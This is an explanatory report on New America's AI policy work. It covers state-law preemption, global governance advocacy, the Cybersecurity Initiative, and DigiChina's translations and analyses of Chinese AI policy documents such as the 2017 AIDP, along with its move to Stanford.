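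Housing discrimination is already illegal, with or without software, but a rejected applicant can't use the law without evidence. A state law requiring landlords to test screening software for bias and publish the results could help provide that evidence, but the framework could put such a law at risk. Saubestre also found a contradiction in the framework's treatment of data, because it would limit the use of children's data to train models while offering industry federal datasets that include information about individual Americans.

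Daniel Castro, who directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took the opposite view in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026). He argued that the US would lead in AI by removing barriers to its use, not by regulating out of fear. The disagreement is partly about cost, since fifty sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. OTI itself warned in 2024 that it might be too early for highly prescriptive rules on foundation models. Saubestre's position is compatible with that warning if states regulate how businesses use AI but not the release of models, a distinction she did not make explicitly.

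### Countries outside the US and China

New America's Planetary Politics initiative works on global governance, often with the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It starts from the premise that a few rich countries build most AI and write most of the rules for it. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), Gordon LaForge noted that the US, Western Europe and China had produced 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models. Private investors had put 30 times as much money into American AI companies as into Indian ones over the previous decade.

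New America's *Networked Governance for Safe and Ethical AI* (2023) presents a paper that the initiative and its partners submitted to the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In August 2024, the initiative used *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* to ask members of the G20, a group of large economies, for a joint statement reflecting the priorities of poorer countries, a meeting of their digital ministers, and a forum through which countries could develop AI together and share datasets and other infrastructure. The forum would be the most useful of these, because a country that lacks data and computing power gains little from a statement. It would also be the hardest to get, since richer members would have to share resources they now control.

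A dinner that Planetary Politics held in September 2024 brought out a disagreement over priorities. Officials in rich countries worry about misuse of AI, while those in poorer countries often worry about "missed use", meaning that restrictions will stop their countries from using AI for development. New America's *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality* (2024) adds that some guests thought this contrast was false, because people in poorer countries also value privacy and other rights. Guests also agreed that many countries do not need the most powerful models for their immediate problems. The summary did not settle whether open models were the "least harmful option" for countries with few resources.

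The Chinese company DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, in the weeks after its release in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). In its comments that March, New America proposed that the US help technology hubs in poorer countries work with one another, partly to increase American influence. The argument about influence was meant for an American audience, and it fits awkwardly with the initiative's aim of giving those countries more power of their own.

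New America scheduled "What is the Third Path for AI?", the first workshop in its Shangri La Series, for May 26–29, 2026. It is not clear which program organized it or what the participants concluded. The title may echo a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at Davos that January. According to The Jakarta Post's *The Promise of a Middle Power Alliance* (2026), Carney urged countries caught between the great powers to combine and "create a third path with impact".

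In AI, one version of that path would be a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that doesn't depend wholly on either power. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that this could work only if a coalition agreed on common standards and pooled its purchasing power. Forethought, a research group, puts more emphasis on bargaining with the US for access to the best models. It thinks the handling of Mythos showed that this access is under threat. Open weights would give such countries some protection, because a foreign company can't withdraw a model they have already downloaded. But as long as the best open models are Chinese, a coalition that relied on them would still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

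### Workforce and city projects

Some of New America's AI work is more practical. Its RethinkAI project encourages city governments to work with local universities on using AI for public services. Shalin Jyotishi works on AI training at community colleges. According to New America, he has also endorsed a bill to create a commission on the future economy. A fellowship pays journalists to report on how government and private investment is changing local economies.

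## The Cybersecurity Initiative and DigiChina's translations of Chinese AI policy

New America's Cybersecurity Initiative published an English translation of the Chinese government's plan for AI more than six years before OTI filed its comments on open-weight models. The four translators all had jobs elsewhere and were part of DigiChina, a translation project that the Initiative then housed.

### The Cybersecurity Initiative

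New America launched the Cybersecurity Initiative in February 2015 with a day-long conference in Washington. Admiral Mike Rogers, who then ran the National Security Agency, and the security expert Bruce Schneier spoke, and more than 3,600 people watched online, according to Arizona State University's *Cybersecurity for a New America*. The initiative aimed to connect people who were debating cybersecurity separately, such as military planners, engineers, business executives and civil liberties lawyers, according to New America's *What is the Cybersecurity initiative?* (2015). Ian Wallace, a former British Ministry of Defence official, directed the program, and the strategist Peter Singer was on the founding team.

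The initiative's main known funder was the Hewlett Foundation, which helped set it up and then gave $500,000 in November 2015 for two years' work. In June 2015 the program appointed 16 fellows, each of whom was to write a policy paper about one big idea. Their topics included insurance against cyberattacks, the market for software vulnerabilities, the moral case for hacking back and the use of AI in cybersecurity, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Fellows Announced* (2015). A year later there were 24 fellows.

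The initiative's later reports included a July 2019 study of Chinese and Russian cyber activity in Latin America, Samm Sacks and Justin Sherman's *Global Data Governance* that December, and Singer's *10 Ways To Hack DC* in June 2020. New America does not appear to have explained why it later closed the initiative. A lack of funding is a plausible reason. The Hewlett Foundation's October 2018 grant was only $75,000 for 22 months, so it would have run out around August 2020. Hewlett later wound down its own cybersecurity grantmaking, as its *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* explains.

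New America's Future Security program now runs a cybersecurity fellowship called #ShareTheMicInCyber. It grew out of a social media campaign of the same name, which Camille Stewart Gloster and Lauren Zabierek started in June 2020 and in which well-known figures in the field drew attention to the work of Black colleagues. The campaign and New America launched the fellowship in August 2022, with early support from Hewlett, Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Schmidt Futures, according to New America's *Camille Stewart Gloster Returns to #ShareTheMicInCyber* (2024). Fellows are mid-career professionals who spend nine months on a research project and three months promoting it. New America's *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2025) lists eight fellows, some of whom were studying AI-enabled cybercrime and sexual deepfakes. New America does not seem to have announced a class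 for 2026.

### How DigiChina started and how it translates

The Chinese government publishes a great deal about its technology policy, but in Chinese, and in bureaucratic language that is hard to follow even in translation. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, often heard people in Washington say that nobody could know what China was doing in this area because it was all secret, and he thought they were wrong.

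In 2017 Webster was at Yale Law School's China Center. He and a group of analysts at other universities, think tanks and consultancies began explaining Chinese documents informally, then asked New America to host the work, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. By 2020 more than 40 people had contributed to over 80 translations and analyses. Many had other employers, so the project was cheap to run, and New America supplied a platform and some staff time but only part of the expertise.

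DigiChina received its first large grant on record in June 2018, when the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, gave it $250,000. The initiative wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussions of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum".

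DigiChina's contributors start by choosing a document, usually a law, plan or draft rule that they expect to matter. Two or more specialists translate it together, putting square brackets around words that are needed in English but absent from the Chinese. Another expert may comment on the draft translation. DigiChina then publishes the full text, often with an analysis by the same people, and corrects it later if necessary.

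After translating the State Council's broad AI plan in 2017, DigiChina translated the industry ministry's three-year plan for carrying it out. The ministry's plan has targets that an outsider could check, such as facial recognition that correctly identifies people more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes by 2020. Triolo and Kania translated it and Webster edited it, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

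Fast translation is most useful while a rule is still a draft. In May and June 2019, Chinese regulators issued several draft rules on data and network security, and DigiChina translated five of them while the public could still comment. Tai and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, noted that foreign lobbying and an American filing at the World Trade Organization had already pushed China to reconsider parts of its 2017 drafts. A foreign company that reads a translation in time may also be able to get a draft reconsidered.

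### The 2017 AI plan

On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). DigiChina published a complete English translation twelve days later. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, Webster, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military. John Costello, a fellow of the Cybersecurity Initiative, commented on the draft.

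The State Council set goals for three dates, listed below from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

| Date | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
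| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan also called for China to have ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, its first AI laws and a way to assess the security of AI systems by 2025, and a more complete legal system by 2030. The State Council acknowledged that China had too few top researchers, lacked "major original results" in basic theory, and depended on others for high-end chips. It wanted companies to choose which technologies to pursue, and it made open-source sharing one of the plan's four basic principles. That principle looks more important now that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models.

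Alongside the translation, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, offered three readings of the plan.

Creemers argued that the AIDP was "not a moonshot". The American Moon program had one clear objective, but the AIDP read to him like a long wish list with little about how to achieve it beyond spending money. He traced this to how China makes policy. The leadership identifies one fundamental problem, which at the time was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity, and officials derive a series of smaller problems from it. AI was supposed to help with many of these, including the cost of health care for an aging population and traffic in large cities. Creemers also thought that some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He did not dismiss the plan, because Chinese officials spend real political capital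 on such documents, but he thought it would be a mistake to see it as a ploy for world domination.

Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology stood to gain from the plan, which they saw as the ministry's work. The ministry was losing influence and could regain some by tying its other programs to AI. It would also get a new office to promote the plan. But Triolo and Webster doubted that officials would really lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best researchers. They also questioned what it means for a country to "lead", since a company with the world's best system for processing Chinese cannot necessarily sell the same product in other languages.

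Kania took the ambitions more seriously. She argued that the plan was more than rhetoric because it had a detailed research agenda and significant funding, and she thought China might surpass the United States. She highlighted "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing resources and research results between civilian and military institutions. The Chinese military hoped to use AI in command decisions and equipment, and the authorities wanted it for surveillance and early warning of threats to social stability. Kania added that adapting civilian breakthroughs for military use might not be straightforward.

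These readings differ mostly in emphasis, and early evidence gave some support to each. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, found that within seven months the science ministry was leading a new office to carry out the plan with 15 other agencies. Three military organizations had places in it, which fits Kania's account. Cities such as Shanghai had issued their own plans. However, they noted that similar national campaigns for "big data" and the internet of things had apparently petered out, and argued that the government was riding a wave of private investment that was well under way before the plan.

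Triolo and Webster's doubts about official leadership have held up best. In 2017 the science ministry named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as its "National Team" for AI. DeepSeek, whose reasoning model shocked global markets in early 2025, was not one of them, though the government may still have helped it indirectly, for example by expanding AI education.

### The translation and talk of an AI arms race

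Readers can quote the translated AIDP for or against the idea that the US and China are in an AI arms race. In it, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". But the AIDP also describes China's weaknesses in chips and basic research, and its hopes for better pensions and medical care.

DigiChina's contributors mostly tried to calm the debate. Webster called "AI arms race" a caricature that tends to prejudge the outcome. Triolo and Goodrich called the many reports that China had already overtaken the United States "unfounded" and pointed out that it was behind in university programs, qualified faculty, the number of AI companies and advanced chips. DigiChina also translated a text on AI competition and policy that senior Chinese officials had heard, so that English readers could see how the subject was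 presented to those officials.

Yet even Triolo and Goodrich, two specialists who were warning against hype, overstated the plan's goal. A table in their essay summarizes the AIDP as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". The translation's phrase, "the world's primary AI innovation center", is ambitious but weaker, since a country can be the main center of a technology without controlling it. A reporter or congressional aide in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

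In November 2017 Kania published *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on Chinese military AI, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Chinese military's interest in AI was real, and some of the evidence for it was in documents like the AIDP. Even accurate translations of those documents were bound to alarm some readers, and some of that alarm was reasonable.

The translation reached military readers through the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University, which republished it in 2021. A computer science course at Florida State University had assigned it by spring 2018. Samm Sacks, a DigiChina contributor who was then a New America fellow on China's digital economy, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019 on "smart competition" with China.

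A republished translation can keep wording that was corrected in the original. DigiChina first called the AIDP the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018, Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match the project's other work and added a note explaining the change. The copy in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* uses "New" in its heading but "Next" in its introduction, which it took from DigiChina's original version. The difference is minor here, and another English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) also uses both words, but a more serious error could have survived in the same way.

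None of this shows how the translation affected American policy. The 2030 goal would have made headlines without DigiChina, and at least one other English version was available. People who read the whole plan would have seen its admissions of weakness and long passages on public services, so for them the translation probably did more to correct the arms-race story than to reinforce it. But far more people must have heard about the 2030 goal than read the plan.

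### The move to Stanford

DigiChina left New America in stages. On June 6, 2019, New America and Stanford University announced that New America would run the project jointly with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which launched that day as part of the university's new Cyber Policy Center. From March 2021, all new DigiChina work appeared at Stanford. The project republished its archive there in October 2021, and in a notice dated October 11, New America directed readers to the Stanford site for any later revisions.

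In the announcement by New America (2019), Wallace said DigiChina needed a university partner "in order to achieve its potential". Webster called Stanford a powerhouse in Chinese studies, and he wanted to build a searchable database of original documents with background entries on Chinese institutions and legal terms. A university is well suited to such long-term reference work.

The 2021 notice doesn't give a reason for ending New America's part in the project. The Cybersecurity Initiative's shrinking budget may have contributed. Webster, the project's editor and a former New America fellow, had also moved to Stanford in 2019.

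The Ford Foundation became DigiChina's main funder, beginning with a grant that Webster expected to "keep the lights on for two years". Ford also continued to fund related work at New America after New America gave up the translation project. In August 2021, five months after the last new DigiChina work appeared on New America's site, Ford approved $250,000 for New America's International Security Program to work on US-China policy and data governance. It added $300,000 in 2023, for a grant that ran until July 2025.

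### DigiChina's work since the move

In April 2023, DigiChina translated China's draft rules on generative AI, which covered training data and the accuracy of model outputs. Regulators revised the draft significantly before the final rules took effect on August 15. English readers can compare the two versions to see what regulators changed after the public comment period.

That same month a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published a proposal for a general AI law. Its main tool was a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit. The team also wanted developers of foundation models to have a mostly external body report on their social responsibility every year, and it proposed technical and human safeguards to keep AI under human control. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023)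 that the team had not explained how regulators would draw up the list. He saw the team's attention to human control as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were coming to share some concerns.

Webster warned readers not to treat the proposal as a forecast. Scholars had produced a draft privacy law for the government in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Such context is a good reason to publish translations with commentary, since someone who had only the 2023 text might easily report that China was about to license AI models.

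In February 2025 DigiChina examined the AI safety institute that China had recently set up after being left out of an international network of such institutes. That May it asked eight specialists, including Triolo and Helen Toner, what was new, old or missing in Xi Jinping's message to a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. The Politburo's only previous study session on AI had been in 2018, soon after the AIDP. DigiChina has also published a lexicon of the terms Chinese writers use for "agentic AI", systems that take actions for a user.

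On December 16, 2025, DigiChina and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence released *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight language models. *Beyond DeepSeek* profiles four prominent model families and finds both differences and common features among them, so DeepSeek alone is a poor guide to what Chinese developers are doing. It also considers what the models mean for policy in other countries, including questions directly relevant to the American debate that OTI joined in 2024. The brief was still the newest item on DigiChina's home page in June 2026.

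Other groups now translate Chinese AI documents too, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Concordia AI and China Law Translate. DigiChina sometimes relies on them. Concordia AI led the translation of the 2023 proposal, and DigiChina sent readers to China Law Translate for the final generative AI rules. The original DigiChina group relied on analysts with other jobs. For CSET, a commercial language company translated the Chinese education ministry's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, and CSET's own translation lead edited the result. CSET's approach is probably better for translating many documents, though DigiChina's analysts could also explain which parts of a plan to take seriously.
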